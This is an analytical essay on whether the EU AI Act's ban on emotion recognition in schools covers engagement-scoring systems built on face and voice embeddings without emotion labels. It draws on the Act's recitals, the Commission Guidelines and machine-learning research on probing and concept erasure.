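# Emotion recognition and biometric data in education under the EU AI Act, and whether systems without emotion labels escape the rules

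## The AI Act, emotion-reading technology and the reasons for the ban

The Artificial Intelligence Act, or AI Act, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(f) of the Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and education institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban plainly covers software that reports a pupil as bored or angry, but it is much less clear whether it covers software that processes the same faces without naming a feeling.

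Suppose a school buys a webcam system for its online lessons. Several times a minute, the software takes an image of each pupil's face, turns it into a few hundred numbers and uses them to compute an engagement score between 0 and 100, which the teacher sees beside the pupil's name. Nobody labelled faces as happy or bored when training the software, and no such word appears on the teacher's screen. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), or "the Guidelines", give this example of a prohibited practice: a school uses an emotion recognition system to infer students' interest and attention. The company that makes the webcam system tells the school that its product recognises no emotions and is therefore not an emotion recognition system, and the question is whether that is correct in law.

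### How the Act works

The Act sorts AI systems by risk, which the European Commission divides into four tiers. The top tier contains the prohibited practices, and the Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine.

| Tier | Consequence | Examples | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Nobody may sell or use the system for this practice | Inferring pupils' emotions from their faces | 2 February 2025 (newest ban: 2 December 2026) |
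| High-risk | Allowed, with duties on matters such as data quality and human oversight | Scoring exams; emotion recognition outside work and education | 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III |
| Transparency | Duty to inform people | Chatbots; emotion recognition where it is allowed | 2 August 2026, with limited exceptions |
| Minimal risk | No specific duties | Spam filters | – |

The same technology can therefore fall into different tiers. Software that infers anger from a voice is illegal when a school uses it on students. A shop may use it on customers, but the software then counts as high-risk and the shop must inform the people exposed to it.

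The Act places duties on two main kinds of actor. A provider develops a system, or has someone develop it, and supplies it under its own name, as the company does in the example. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, as the school does. For high-risk systems, the provider has most of the duties. *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act and Its Implications for AI in Education*, a set of slides by Agne Limante, a legal officer at the Commission's AI Office, lists the checks before sale as duties of providers, and matters such as correct use and human supervision as duties of deployers. The ban applies to both, so the company may not sell a prohibited system, and the school may not use one even if somebody sells it.

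The recitals and the Commission's Guidelines help readers interpret the Act's articles, but neither has the same legal force as the articles. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs before the articles that give the legislature's reasons. They are not binding on their own, but courts and authorities use them to interpret the articles, according to the website that publishes *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*. The Guidelines have even less legal weight. The Commission published them on 4 February 2025, two days after the ban began to apply, and has offered them in all EU languages since 29 July 2025. It states in them that they are non-binding, that their examples are "merely indicative", and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. A national authority will probably start from the Guidelines when it looks at a product like the webcam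 system, but a company or authority that relies on them could still lose in court.

### What changed in 2026

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. The ban was one of the first parts to apply, and national authorities have been able to enforce it since 2 August 2025, according to *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a series of analyses by the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank.

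The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force three days later. It changed Article 5 only by adding two points, on AI-generated intimate images of people who have not consented and on child sexual abuse material (the Commission counts them as one practice), and two paragraphs that explain them. It did not change the wording of Article 5(1)(f), the Act's definitions of biometric data and of an emotion recognition system, or the list of high-risk uses in Annex III. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* concludes that the amendment neither suspends nor defers the existing prohibitions.

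Under the new bans, a provider is liable for a system it did not intend for the forbidden purpose if, roughly, the forbidden output is foreseeable and reproducible and the safeguards are inadequate. The legislature wrote no such test for the ban on inferring emotions. This matters for the webcam system because how much weight a company's own description of its product carries under that ban is still a matter of interpretation.

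The amendment's larger effect was to delay the start of the duties for high-risk systems listed in Annex III, which include several educational uses, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The European Union said it did this because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Systems already on the market by the new date stay exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. For now, the delay makes the exact scope of the ban matter more than the Act's designers planned, because an engagement system covered by the ban is already illegal, while one outside it will face none of the Act's high-risk duties for another year.

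### Affective computing, encoders and embeddings

Mateusz Kupiec's *Teaching without emotions* describes affective computing as the field that designs technology to detect and respond to human emotions. These systems use signals such as facial expressions, tone of voice or gaze to estimate how someone probably feels. In the classic design, people label recordings with emotions such as "bored" or "angry". The software learns which patterns go with which label, then applies the labels to new recordings of other people. Companies offer these systems for advertising, customer service, and detecting depression or lies. The European Commission's own list of uses includes monitoring learners' attention or engagement.

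Many newer systems start from an encoder, a model already trained on a large collection of images, videos or recordings. The encoder turns each new input into an embedding, a list of numbers that is often several hundred entries long. No engineer decides what each entry (or "latent feature") stands for. Training adjusts the encoder until inputs that are alike, in whatever respects mattered for the training task, get similar lists. A much smaller model, the prediction head, then turns the embedding into the output the customer wants. A developer can train this head without emotion labels, using test results or teachers' ratings of engagement instead. Here, "latent-feature system" means a system, such as the webcam system, that predicts something about a person from embeddings of their face, voice or movement, outputs no emotion labels and used none to train its prediction head.

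### The scientific objection

Recital 44 gives the legislature's reasons for the ban. The first is "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of systems that identify or infer emotions, and the recital lists three shortcomings. Reliability is limited because people who feel the same emotion do not consistently show it in the same way. Specificity is lacking because the same expression can accompany different emotions. Generalisability is limited because a pattern found in one culture or situation may not hold in another.

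The Commission's Guidelines refer to a 2019 review that raises such doubts, *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four co-authors. Barrett and her colleagues examined the common belief that anger, sadness, happiness, disgust, fear and surprise each have a distinct facial expression that reliably reveals them. They went through more than 1,000 published findings, according to the Waisman Center's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report* (2019), a notice from a co-author's laboratory. They found that typical studies fail to capture how differently people express and interpret emotions in real life, and that the same scowl or smile can stand for different emotions in different situations. As Shinnosuke Horiuchi summarizes the review in *Governing Mental-State Inference* (2026), facial movements sometimes vary with emotions,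 but the evidence does not support treating a particular configuration as a reliable, specific and context-independent sign of one. These three criteria correspond closely to the three shortcomings in the recital.

Barrett goes further in a later article, summarised in Northeastern University's *Context reconsidered*, arguing that the psychological meaning of any single signal depends entirely on its relation to its context. Before the 2019 review, Dacher Keltner of the University of California, Berkeley, and a co-author disputed a newspaper article by Barrett and defended research, in a tradition going back to Darwin, that finds universal patterns in how people interpret facial expressions. Their reply therefore does not address the review's evidence. It also concerns how people interpret expressions, which may not match what the person feels. People everywhere might agree that a face looks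 angry when the person is concentrating.

Only part of this criticism applies to a system like the one in the example. Its main target is inferring a named emotion from a facial movement. According to the press release reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Emotion-detection applications built on outdated science*, such technology may detect facial movements but not their "psychological meaning". A latent-feature system does not explicitly make that inference. It can use anything in the image that correlates with high engagement ratings, whether or not psychologists can attach an emotion to it, and it might predict those ratings rather well. The part that still applies is that a model trained on one group of pupils can misjudge others whose facial behaviour differs. If weak science were the only argument against emotion recognition in schools, the makers of latent-feature systems would have a fairly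 good answer to it.

### Unequal power, and which reason carries the ban

The second reason in Recital 44 is the imbalance of power at work and in education. According to the recital, this imbalance and the intrusiveness of the systems could together lead to detrimental treatment of individuals or whole groups. A pupil can hardly refuse a camera that the school requires, and the people who see the system's score often also give the marks. The European Commission calls workers and students "particularly vulnerable" and treats the imbalance as the reason the ban is limited to these two settings.

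Regulators had used similar reasoning before the Act existed. In 2022 the Hungarian data protection authority found that Budapest Bank had broken data protection law by using AI to analyse emotions in recorded voices, and it stressed the weak position of employees as subordinates. In its analysis of emotion recognition, the Future of Privacy Forum compares the ban's reasoning with that case and names unequal power as the main reason for the ban.

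Commentators disagree about which of the two reasons is the main one. Kupiec describes unnamed critics who think the legislature tied the ban too closely to the poor quality of present systems. They argue that once engineers fix the technical flaws, the justification disappears and a loophole opens. Kupiec disagrees. He argues that the primary ground is the structural imbalance between institutions and individuals, because turning pupils' emotions into signals for managing them creates surveillance that they can neither see nor easily contest. "Even the most accurate systems would not change this," he writes. Horiuchi, who writes about regulating mental-state inference in general, also distinguishes the harm done by inaccurate inferences from the harm done by accurate inferences used coercively.

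The recital gives the critics some support. It opens with the scientific concerns and presents the risks of discrimination and intrusion as following from them ("Therefore"). But the scope of the ban is hard to explain on scientific grounds. The Act permits emotion recognition in shops, where a system that misreads faces in a classroom would misread them too. The exception for medical uses would also make little sense if inaccuracy were the decisive objection, since an error in therapy can do at least as much damage as an error in a lesson.

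Article 5(1)(f) contains no accuracy threshold, so a provider cannot escape the ban by proving that its system works. Better science could still matter when the EU reviews the list of prohibited practices, as the Act requires, or when a court uses the recital to settle a doubtful case, such as one about a system without emotion labels. A judge who thinks the ban exists because software misreads emotions may see little reason to extend it to software that claims to read none. The missing label would matter less to a judge who thinks the ban exists because schools hold power over pupils, since the score reaches the same teacher and can have the same consequences. Even so, the article covers only systems that infer emotions, and a concern about power cannot extend it to systems that do not.

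The history of the ban mostly supports Kupiec. The Commission's proposal of 21 April 2021 did not include emotion recognition in its list of prohibited practices. Two months later, in *Joint Opinion 5/2021* (2021), the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor called the use of AI to infer emotions "highly undesirable" and asked for it to be prohibited in every setting, except for well-specified health or research purposes. They separately asked for a ban on AI systems whose scientific validity was unproven, and gave the polygraph as an example. The legislature did not adopt this science-based ban. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to prohibit emotion recognition in law enforcement, border management, workplaces and education. The final Act of 2024 kept the ban only for workplaces and education, and replaced the proposed exception for health or research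 with one for medical or safety reasons.

The Act treats emotion recognition in policing and border control as high-risk but does not ban it, even though few people have less power than a suspect in a police station or an asylum seeker at a border. Unequal power explains the ban in schools and workplaces better than weak science does, but it does not explain why the ban leaves out the police.

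## How a system can use faces and voices without emotion labels

The company behind the webcam system may be right that it used no emotion labels, but the system may still use emotional information. An encoder can learn to detect this information during training and include it, unlabeled, in the embedding, where it can raise or lower the engagement score. Whether this happens depends on the system's design, and often nobody can tell without running tests.

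### From the camera to the score

Software finds each face in the recorded images, cuts it out and scales it to a fixed size. In recorded sound, it finds the stretches of speech and separates the speakers. The encoder turns each face or stretch of speech into an embedding, and the prediction head uses the embedding to produce the score on the teacher's screen. In an online lesson, the pupil's login links the score to a name. A camera at the front of a classroom films everyone at once, so the system needs a further step to match each score to a pupil.

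Sümer, Goldberg and colleagues built most of this process for research in *Multimodal Engagement Analysis from Facial Videos in the Classroom* (2021), but without the teacher's screen. They filmed 47 lessons at a German secondary school and analysed 15 students, seven in Grade 8 and eight in Grade 12. A face detector found the faces in the video, and a face recognition model compared each one with reference pictures of the students so that the software could follow the same person through a lesson. A separate encoder turned each face into 2,048 numbers, which a prediction head used to classify each second of video as low, medium or high engagement.

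To train the head, the researchers needed examples with known answers. Two raters watched the videos and moved a joystick along a scale from -2, for disturbing behaviour unrelated to the lesson, to +2, for highly engaged participation. The researchers averaged the two ratings and divided the scale into the three levels. Nobody named an emotion at this stage, and the raters did not have to decide whether engagement is itself an emotion.

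The researchers used embeddings because an encoder does not need exact measurements of facial points, such as the corners of the mouth. Older systems rely on those measurements, but the students sat between 2 and 10 metres from the cameras and often looked away, so a standard tool of this type could process only about 30 to 40 per cent of the faces with confidence.

### Four designs

Systems that follow this process can differ in how the encoder was built and in how its output is converted into a result. Emotion labels can be used in either step, in both, or not at all.

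| Design | What the encoder learned from | Where emotion labels can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion-trained encoder without its last layer | Faces or voices with emotion labels | Before anyone trains the prediction head |
| General encoder | Captioned images, or images or speech alone | Only if the developer adapts the encoder |
| Clustering of embeddings | Either of the above | When somebody interprets the groups |
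| General multimodal model | Large collections of text, images and sound | In the question or the answer |

Sümer and colleagues used an emotion-trained encoder called Affect-Net. They trained a neural network to sort faces into seven categories, such as happy, sad and angry, and it reached 58 per cent accuracy. As the embedding, they used the numbers from just before the last layer, which picks the category. The system no longer outputs "angry", but the remaining layers still contain what the network learned to tell an angry face from a happy one. The technique is still in use. *A Two-Stage Dual-Modality Model for Facial Emotional Expression Recognition* (2026) describes adapting a newer encoder, DINOv2, on two collections of emotion-labelled faces, then discarding the classifier and keeping the encoder. The adapted encoder was then used to recognise expressions, but a company could attach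 an engagement head instead. The product would be a latent-feature system because its head was trained without emotion labels, even though thousands were used to train its encoder.

For comparison, Sümer and colleagues trained a second encoder, Attention-Net, to estimate which way a head is turned. They measured results by AUC, which is roughly the chance that a classifier ranks a random pair of examples in the right order (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). They always tested on a student whose videos were not used in training. The best classifiers using head-pose embeddings reached 0.620 in Grade 8 and 0.720 in Grade 12, compared with 0.610 and 0.622 for the best using emotion-trained embeddings. Combining the two kinds of embeddings helped slightly in Grade 8 but not in Grade 12.

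Head direction alone predicted the raters' judgements at least as well as facial expression did. This is the study's most useful finding for judging latent-feature systems, because it shows that an engagement score need not depend on emotional expressions. But the evidence comes from only 15 students, and an encoder that processes whole faces may retain some information about expression even if it was trained to estimate head pose.

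An AUC of .720 is also well below what a teacher would need. One of the better Grade 12 classifiers recognised only about 10 per cent of the moments that raters had marked as low engagement, and classified 46 per cent of them as high. Adding 60 seconds of labelled video of the individual student raised the average AUC by .084. The researchers saw their system as a tool for research on teaching and wrote that they "strongly oppose any use" of it to monitor real classrooms.

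A general encoder learns from a much broader task. CLIP learned to match images with their captions, the original DINOv2 learned from images alone, and speech encoders such as HuBERT learn by predicting hidden parts of recordings. Nobody has to label a face as sad for any of this, although some of CLIP's training captions will have mentioned smiles or tears. The maker of the webcam system uses a general encoder unchanged and trains only the head.

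General encoders hold a good deal of emotional information even without emotion training. *Learning Transferable Facial Emotion Representations from Large-Scale Semantically Rich Captions* (2025) reports that CLIP, used without such training, correctly classified only about 22 per cent of the clips in DFEW, a collection of videos showing seven emotions, which is little better than guessing. *CLAIP-Emo* (2025) left CLIP and a similar encoder for sound unchanged, trained a small model on top of them with emotion labels, and got 74.3 per cent right on the same collection. Retraining all of the encoders' parameters on emotion data gave 74.1 per cent, and a lighter adaptation gave 79.8. Most of the useful information was therefore already in the unchanged embeddings, although identifying the emotions reliably took a small model trained with labels.

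Developers can also adapt a general encoder to the classroom. Zhao, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Context-Aware Academic Emotion Dataset and Benchmark*, collected 2,649 video clips of 136 university students in classrooms, libraries, laboratories and dormitories. Annotators sorted the clips into enjoyment, neutrality, confusion, fatigue and distraction. Their system, CLIP-CAER, runs both the student's face and the whole scene through CLIP, combines the embeddings over time and picks the category whose written description has the most similar embedding. The researchers retrained CLIP's image encoder on the labelled clips, so the adapted encoder had learned from emotion labels. A company that added an engagement head to this encoder would be selling the first design in the table, even if its marketing mentioned only CLIP.

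CLIP-CAER averaged 68.0 per cent correct across the five categories, where guessing would give 20. With faces alone, it averaged 61.2 per cent. Adding the scene helped most with distraction, raising accuracy from 51 to 70 per cent, because a phone in the hand is often a clearer sign than the face. Zhao and colleagues also tested the system on primary school pupils aged about ten and describe the result as robust generalisation. That seems generous, because the average fell to 41.4 per cent. Accuracy was 10 per cent for enjoyment, and the system recognised none of the confused pupils, though the collection had fewer than 470 videos and some categories must have been very small.

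Clustering needs no labels. Suppose a developer has 10,000 face embeddings from recorded lessons and wants six groups. A common algorithm places six points among the embeddings and assigns each embedding to the nearest point. It then moves each point to the average of its group and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. The output for each embedding is a group number, such as 4. The algorithm does not specifically group faces by emotion, so images of the same pupil, or from the same dark room, may end up together more readily than two images of yawns. Embeddings reflect many features of a face at once. *Unmasking Face Embeddings* (Rubab, Tong and Ross, 2026) showed that after one linear conversion, even embeddings trained only to tell people apart could be searched with phrases such as "a smiling young woman with blond hair".

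A group number means nothing to a teacher until somebody interprets it. The developer might watch some clips from group 4, notice a lot of yawning and call the group "tired". Or they might notice only that pupils who spend much of the lesson in group 4 get lower marks, and colour the group red on the teacher's screen. The software and the groups are the same in both cases, but the developer uses an emotion label only in the first.

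A general multimodal model needs neither a separate prediction head nor training by the school's supplier. *Toward Multimodal Emotion Recognition and Generation with Large Language Models* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how such models work. Encoders turn the images or sound into embeddings, and further components convert these into a form that a language model can process together with a written question. The model then writes its answer one word or part of a word at a time, choosing whichever it calculates to be most probable given the question, the recording and the answer so far. Depending on the question, the answer can be an emotion label, a numerical score or an explanation. A school could therefore ask for an attention score between 0 and 100 and never see an emotion word. If teachers can edit the question, they can also get emotion labels from the same product.

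*Using Vision Language Models to Detect Students' Academic Emotion through Facial Expressions* (Wang, Yang and Chen, 2025) tested two models of this type on 5,000 images of students watching instructional videos, 1,000 for each of five expressions. Neither model had been trained for the task. Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct classified 51.2 per cent of the images correctly and Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct 55.5 per cent. Guessing would be correct 20 per cent of the time.

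The averages hide large differences between expressions, which the researchers measured mainly by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if a model finds most images in a category and rarely puts other images in it. For happy faces, Llama scored 0.92 and Qwen 0.83. For confused faces, Llama scored 0.27 and Qwen 0.65. All the scores for neutral and tired faces were between 0.49 and 0.59. Both models failed almost entirely on distraction: Llama scored 0.04 and found 2 per cent of the distracted students, while Qwen scored 0.01 and found 1 per cent. The two models are small and date from September 2024 and January 2025, so the results are a poor guide to what the strongest models can do now. They do show that software not built for classrooms could already recognise some students' expressions from a written instruction.

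### The same score with and without named emotions

A small calculation shows how little an emotion label can matter to a system's output. Suppose an encoder turns a pupil's face into an embedding of only three numbers:

z = (z1, z2, z3) = (0.8, -0.2, 0.5)

One company's system first calculates two emotions and then uses them to calculate engagement:

- boredom = z1 - z3 = 0.8 - 0.5 = 0.3
- confusion = 2·z2 + z3 = -0.4 + 0.5 = 0.1
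- engagement = 1 - boredom - 0.5·confusion = 1 - 0.3 - 0.05 = 0.65

A competitor's system has a single prediction head, which calculates engagement directly:

engagement = 1 - z1 - z2 + 0.5·z3 = 1 - 0.8 + 0.2 + 0.25 = 0.65

Putting the formulas for boredom and confusion into the first company's last line gives 1 - (z1 - z3) - 0.5·(2·z2 + z3), which simplifies to 1 - z1 - z2 + 0.5·z3. The two systems will therefore give every pupil the same score for every possible embedding. A teacher who sees only the scores cannot tell which product the school bought, although only the first contains emotion labels, the variables "boredom" and "confusion".

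The example shows that a head without emotion labels can do the same calculation as a system with them, but not that a head trained on engagement ratings will learn these weights. The results with Attention-Net suggest that training might instead produce a head that relies almost entirely on a number that reflects which way a person's head is facing.

The algebra also doesn't prove that the competitor's head measures boredom. Its formula can be written as 1 - (z1 + z2) + 0.5·z3. If z1 + z2 reflected how far the pupil's face is turned, and z3 how upright the pupil sits, one could just as well call the result a posture score. Anyone can split a formula like this into parts and name them. For the emotional description to be more than a choice of words, z1 - z3 has to rise when pupils look bored and the score has to depend on that difference, both of which researchers can test.

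### What probes find in embeddings

A probe tests whether an embedding contains a given piece of information. The researcher leaves the encoder unchanged, collects recordings with known emotion labels, and trains a simple classifier to predict the labels from the embeddings. If the classifier does well on new recordings, the embeddings contain information about emotion. The classifier has to be simple, since a powerful one might learn to compute the emotion itself from other features in the embedding.

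With hundreds of numbers per embedding, even a simple classifier can find patterns that arise by chance. *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model* (2026) used a common safeguard. It trained every probe a second time with the labels shuffled at random, and counted only performance above that of the shuffled version as evidence.

For voices the evidence is strong, at least when actors are speaking. In *Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition*, Giordano, Giacomelli and colleagues (2026) used 6,902 Italian recordings of 431 people acting out six emotions or speaking neutrally. They trained small probes on the outputs of three general speech encoders and tested them on different speakers. The best probe identified the acted category with an average of 82.5 per cent correct across the seven categories, where guessing would give about 14. Human listeners chose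 the category the speaker had been asked to perform 66.4 per cent of the time. The probe had the advantage of more than 4,000 labelled training examples, but nobody had trained the encoders to recognise emotions.

Giordano and colleagues also tested probes using the majority view of five listeners as the correct answer, instead of the instruction to the speaker. The best probe trained on that majority view scored 74.6 per cent. Neither the listeners' view nor the instruction records what the speaker felt. A probe for acted boredom tests whether an embedding distinguishes people performing boredom, but pupils who are privately bored may sound quite different. Probes may also perform worse on everyday speech. The problem that Barrett and her colleagues described for facial expressions therefore applies to the tests as well as to the products.

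For faces, Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, examined the internal numbers of general multimodal models. For each of six emotions, including anger, they averaged a model's numbers over many images of faces showing that emotion, then subtracted what all six averages had in common. This gave a direction for each emotion, comparable to z1 - z3 in the example. They then classified new faces using only these directions. With Qwen3-VL, they correctly classified 93 per cent of happy faces but only 34 per cent of disgusted or surprised ones. Average accuracy was about 51 per cent, three times the rate for guessing.

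Even a very successful probe does not show that a product uses the information it finds. An embedding may distinguish bored from interested faces while the engagement head gives that difference a weight of zero. Xing and colleagues tested whether a model uses such information by changing its internal numbers and observing the output. When they shifted Qwen3-VL's numbers in the direction of an emotion, the probability that the model would name that emotion typically rose by a factor of about 140. On average, the shift changed the model's judgement of emotion for 47 per cent of the images in one test and its judgement of gender for only 2 per cent.

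Another of their results is closer to the webcam system. Pushing the model in the direction of anger or fear also made it more likely to answer "dangerous" when choosing between "safe" and "dangerous", and pushing it towards happiness made "safe" more likely. Neither answer names an emotion, but both depended on information about emotion inside the model. This was a strong, artificial push in one model, and the answers were about danger rather than engagement. Still, the result is a real example of such dependence, while the three-number calculation shows only that it is possible.

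### Removing an emotion from an embedding

A company might try to settle the matter by deleting emotional information before the prediction head can use it. Researchers call this concept erasure. In the example, the simplest version subtracts the part of z along the boredom direction (1, 0, -1). This changes z from (0.8, -0.2, 0.5) to (0.65, -0.2, 0.65), so boredom becomes 0.65 - 0.65 = 0.

Erasure can also test what a head relies on. The competitor's direct formula now gives 1 - 0.65 + 0.2 + 0.325 = 0.875 instead of 0.65, so its score depended on the deleted part of the embedding. A head that used only z2 would have given the same score before and after. The test is imperfect, though, because some of the change in the score came from confusion, which also rose, from 0.1 to 0.25, as its formula shares z3 with boredom.

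Methods for real embeddings are more careful. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined one called LEACE, which makes the smallest average change to the embeddings that gives two groups, such as bored and not bored, the same average embedding. On the data used to calculate the change, no linear probe can then do better than giving everyone the same answer.

That guarantee covers only linear methods. If some bored pupils have very high values in one position of the embedding and others very low ones, while interested pupils fall in the middle, the two groups can have the same average. A linear probe then finds no difference, but a classifier that measures distance from the middle can still pick out the bored pupils. He and colleagues found that this gap matters in practice. They erased facial attributes from the embeddings that CLIP, DINOv2 and two other general encoders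 produced for photographs of celebrities, then trained new classifiers, including small neural networks, to recover them. On average, the classifiers kept between 91.5 and 97.3 per cent of their advantage over guessing, depending on the encoder. They compared people who shared a second attribute, so that the classifiers could not guess one attribute from the other. They did not test emotions as such, but there is no obvious reason why boredom should be easier to remove.

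Removing unwanted information is also difficult when it is closely related to what the system is supposed to predict, as boredom presumably is to engagement. LEACE forces every linear score to have the same average for bored pupils as for pupils who are not bored. But bored pupils are less often engaged, so an accurate engagement score should be lower for them on average. The averages can match only if bored pupils receive higher scores than equally engaged pupils who are not bored, and that difference again reveals boredom. For any two associated yes-or-no characteristics, He and colleagues proved that erasure must either destroy the linear signal for the task or leave the unwanted characteristic linearly detectable among people with the same task label.

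In their medical example, they erased the presence of a chest tube from chest X-ray embeddings meant for diagnosing collapsed lungs. Doctors often use these tubes to treat a collapsed lung. After the erasure, the AUC of a linear diagnosis fell from .907 to .731, but a classifier could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis, with an AUC of .771.

*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) presents a stronger method, after which attempts to recover some concepts, including gender in word embeddings, did little better than guessing. The method worked better when it kept fewer dimensions of the embedding, so a company that wants thorough erasure may have to discard other useful information.

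Probing and erasure also require labelled examples. To show that its engagement score does not depend on boredom, the company behind the webcam system would need faces labelled as bored.

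## What counts as inferring an emotion

A probe or an erasure test can show that an engagement score depends partly on boredom. Whether that makes the system illegal depends on the Act's wording on emotion recognition, which varies from one part to another.

| Provision | What the system does | What it finds out | Mentions biometric data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 5(1)(f), the ban | "infer" | Emotions | No |
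| Article 3(39), the definition of an emotion recognition system | "identifying or inferring" | Emotions or intentions | Yes |
| Recital 44, the reasons for the ban | "identify or infer", later "detect" | Emotions; in one sentence, emotions or intentions | Yes |

The ban does not use the defined term "emotion recognition system". A company that sells face-reading software to schools could therefore argue that its product identifies emotions without inferring them, or that it infers intentions, which the ban does not mention. It could also argue that what the product detects, such as tiredness or a smile, is not an emotion.

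### Identifying and inferring

In paragraph 246 of the Guidelines, the European Commission distinguishes identifying an emotion from inferring one. A system identifies an emotion when it compares biometric data, such as a voice or a facial expression, directly with an emotion programmed into it beforehand. It infers an emotion when it deduces the emotion through its own analysis, which includes using machine learning to learn from data how to detect emotions.

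Software identifies anger if it checks faces against a rule an engineer wrote, such as that lowered eyebrows and pressed lips mean anger. It infers anger if it found its own pattern in, say, 10,000 labelled faces. The distinction is not always clear. The emotion-trained network that Sümer and colleagues used could assign faces only to seven categories that people had fixed in advance, but it learned which faces belonged in each. It would probably count as inferring, because the Commission expressly mentions machine learning when describing inference.

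The Commission reads the ban as covering both identifying and inferring emotions. If it covered only inferring, a school could legally use a crude system with hand-written rules but not a more sophisticated one. The Commission argues that inferring "generally encompasses identifying as a prerequisite", that Recital 44 uses both verbs, and that the ban should have a similar scope to the Act's other rules on emotion recognition, which rely on its definition of an emotion recognition system.

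The argument that identification is a prerequisite for inference is weak support for reading the ban to cover both. Even if every inference begins with an identification, a ban on inferring does not obviously cover a system that identifies an emotion and stops there. The argument also fits poorly with paragraph 246, where identifying and inferring are two ways of reaching the same result. Recital 44 is better evidence, because it expresses doubts about systems that "identify or infer" emotions and concludes that the law should prohibit systems for detecting people's emotional state at work and in education. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the Dutch data protection authority also reads the ban as covering both.

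This point matters little for latent-feature systems, because their encoders and prediction heads learn from data, and nobody programs in an emotion for them to compare that data against. If such a system detects anything about emotions, it does so by inference, although its maker may still argue that an inference needs an emotion label.

### Emotions and intentions

The Act does not define emotions or intentions. The Future of Privacy Forum suggests that the emotions named in the Act are reactions to a situation, while an intention concerns the future. Its examples include software that detects from an employee's face in video calls that the employee means to resign, and software that detects that a student intends to drop out.

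The Commission treats the ban as covering both. In paragraph 245 it refers to systems "identifying or inferring emotions or intentions", and in paragraph 247 it says both concepts should be understood broadly. The reason is again consistency with the definition in Article 3(39).

The Forum finds the ban narrower than that. The legislature wrote "emotions or intentions" in the definition but only "emotions" in the ban, and the difference seems deliberate. The Forum also says that Recital 44 does not mention intentions, but it does. One sentence warns that systems identifying or inferring "emotions or intentions" may discriminate and intrude on people's rights. However, the sentence on what the law should prohibit mentions only systems that detect "the emotional state of individuals". The recital therefore shows that the legislature was worried about inferred intentions, but not that it banned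 inferring them.

On 31 October 2024, three months before the Commission's Guidelines appeared, the Dutch authority published a call for input on how to interpret the ban. According to DataGuidance's *Netherlands*, a notice from a regulatory information service, the authority explained that emotion recognition systems include those that determine emotions and intentions as well as those that infer them. As DataGuidance reports it, this explanation concerns the defined term "emotion recognition system", whose definition already includes intentions, although the Forum counts it as a reading of the ban itself. The authority applies that term to the ban, as the Commission does, so a second regulator supports the Commission's reading without adding a new argument.

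Werner (2025), in *Dutch Regulators Call for Clarity on AI Emotion Recognition Ban*, describes the authority's February 2025 summary of the consultation responses. Respondents complained that "emotions", "intentions" and "physical states" were so vaguely defined that they could not tell which applications the ban covered.

Reading the ban strictly by its own words also has a disadvantage for providers. The requirement that a system use biometric data appears only in the definition in Article 3(39), as does the word "intentions". Without that requirement, the ban could cover software that looks for sadness in pupils' essays. Anyone who applies the biometric requirement but leaves out intentions therefore needs a reason to treat the two differently. The Forum takes this position, which is defensible if one thinks that a definition may narrow a ban backed by fines but should not extend it beyond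 its wording.

On the wording alone, the Forum has the better argument. But a national authority is more likely to start from the Commission's view, so a company that sells schools an intention detector takes a considerable risk. Even if the Forum is right, the product would still be regulated as high-risk, because it would meet the definition of an emotion recognition system.

### An open list of emotions

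Recital 18 lists eleven emotions: happiness, sadness, anger, surprise, disgust, embarrassment, excitement, shame, contempt, satisfaction and amusement. The words "such as" come before them, and the Commission concludes that the list is not exhaustive. Fear is missing, although it is among the six emotions that Barrett and her colleagues examined, and its absence can hardly mean that a school may use a fear detector. Boredom and anxiety are missing too, yet the Commission uses both as examples of what a prohibited system might measure.

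Psychologists cannot supply a complete list of emotions. According to the review *Naturalistic multimodal emotion data with deep learning can advance the theoretical understanding* (2025), emotion scientists "have yet to agree on what emotions exactly are". Some regard emotions as innate responses, others as constructions of the mind, evaluations of a situation or self-organising states. A court deciding whether confusion is an emotion could find experts for either answer. It would probably give more weight to the purpose of the ban and to how closely confusion resembles the states listed in the recital. Attention, interest and engagement are even harder to classify because they involve thought and behaviour as well as feeling.

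In paragraph 248 of the Guidelines, the Commission says that a provider cannot avoid the ban by calling its output an attitude. For example, the ban covers a system that finds a person to be showing "an angry attitude". The Future of Privacy Forum understands this to mean that attitudes and emotions are equivalent under the ban. That reading goes further than the example, in which the attitude contains a listed emotion, anger. A "positive attitude to mathematics" might mean that a pupil enjoys the subject or that the pupil thinks it is useful, and the Commission does not discuss such cases.

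### Physical states and visible expressions

Recital 18 excludes physical states "such as pain or fatigue" from emotions and intentions. The Commission adds that identifying whether a person is sick is not emotion recognition. This exclusion is separate from the ban's exception for medical and safety reasons. A system that infers emotions needs that exception to be legal in a school, but one that infers only pain does not, because the ban doesn't cover it.

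The recital also excludes "the mere detection of readily apparent expressions, gestures or movements". Examples are a smile or a frown, a movement of the hands, arms or head, and a raised or whispering voice. The Commission describes a television broadcaster that uses a device to count how often its newsreaders smile at the camera. The newsreaders are at work, but the device does not recognise emotions.

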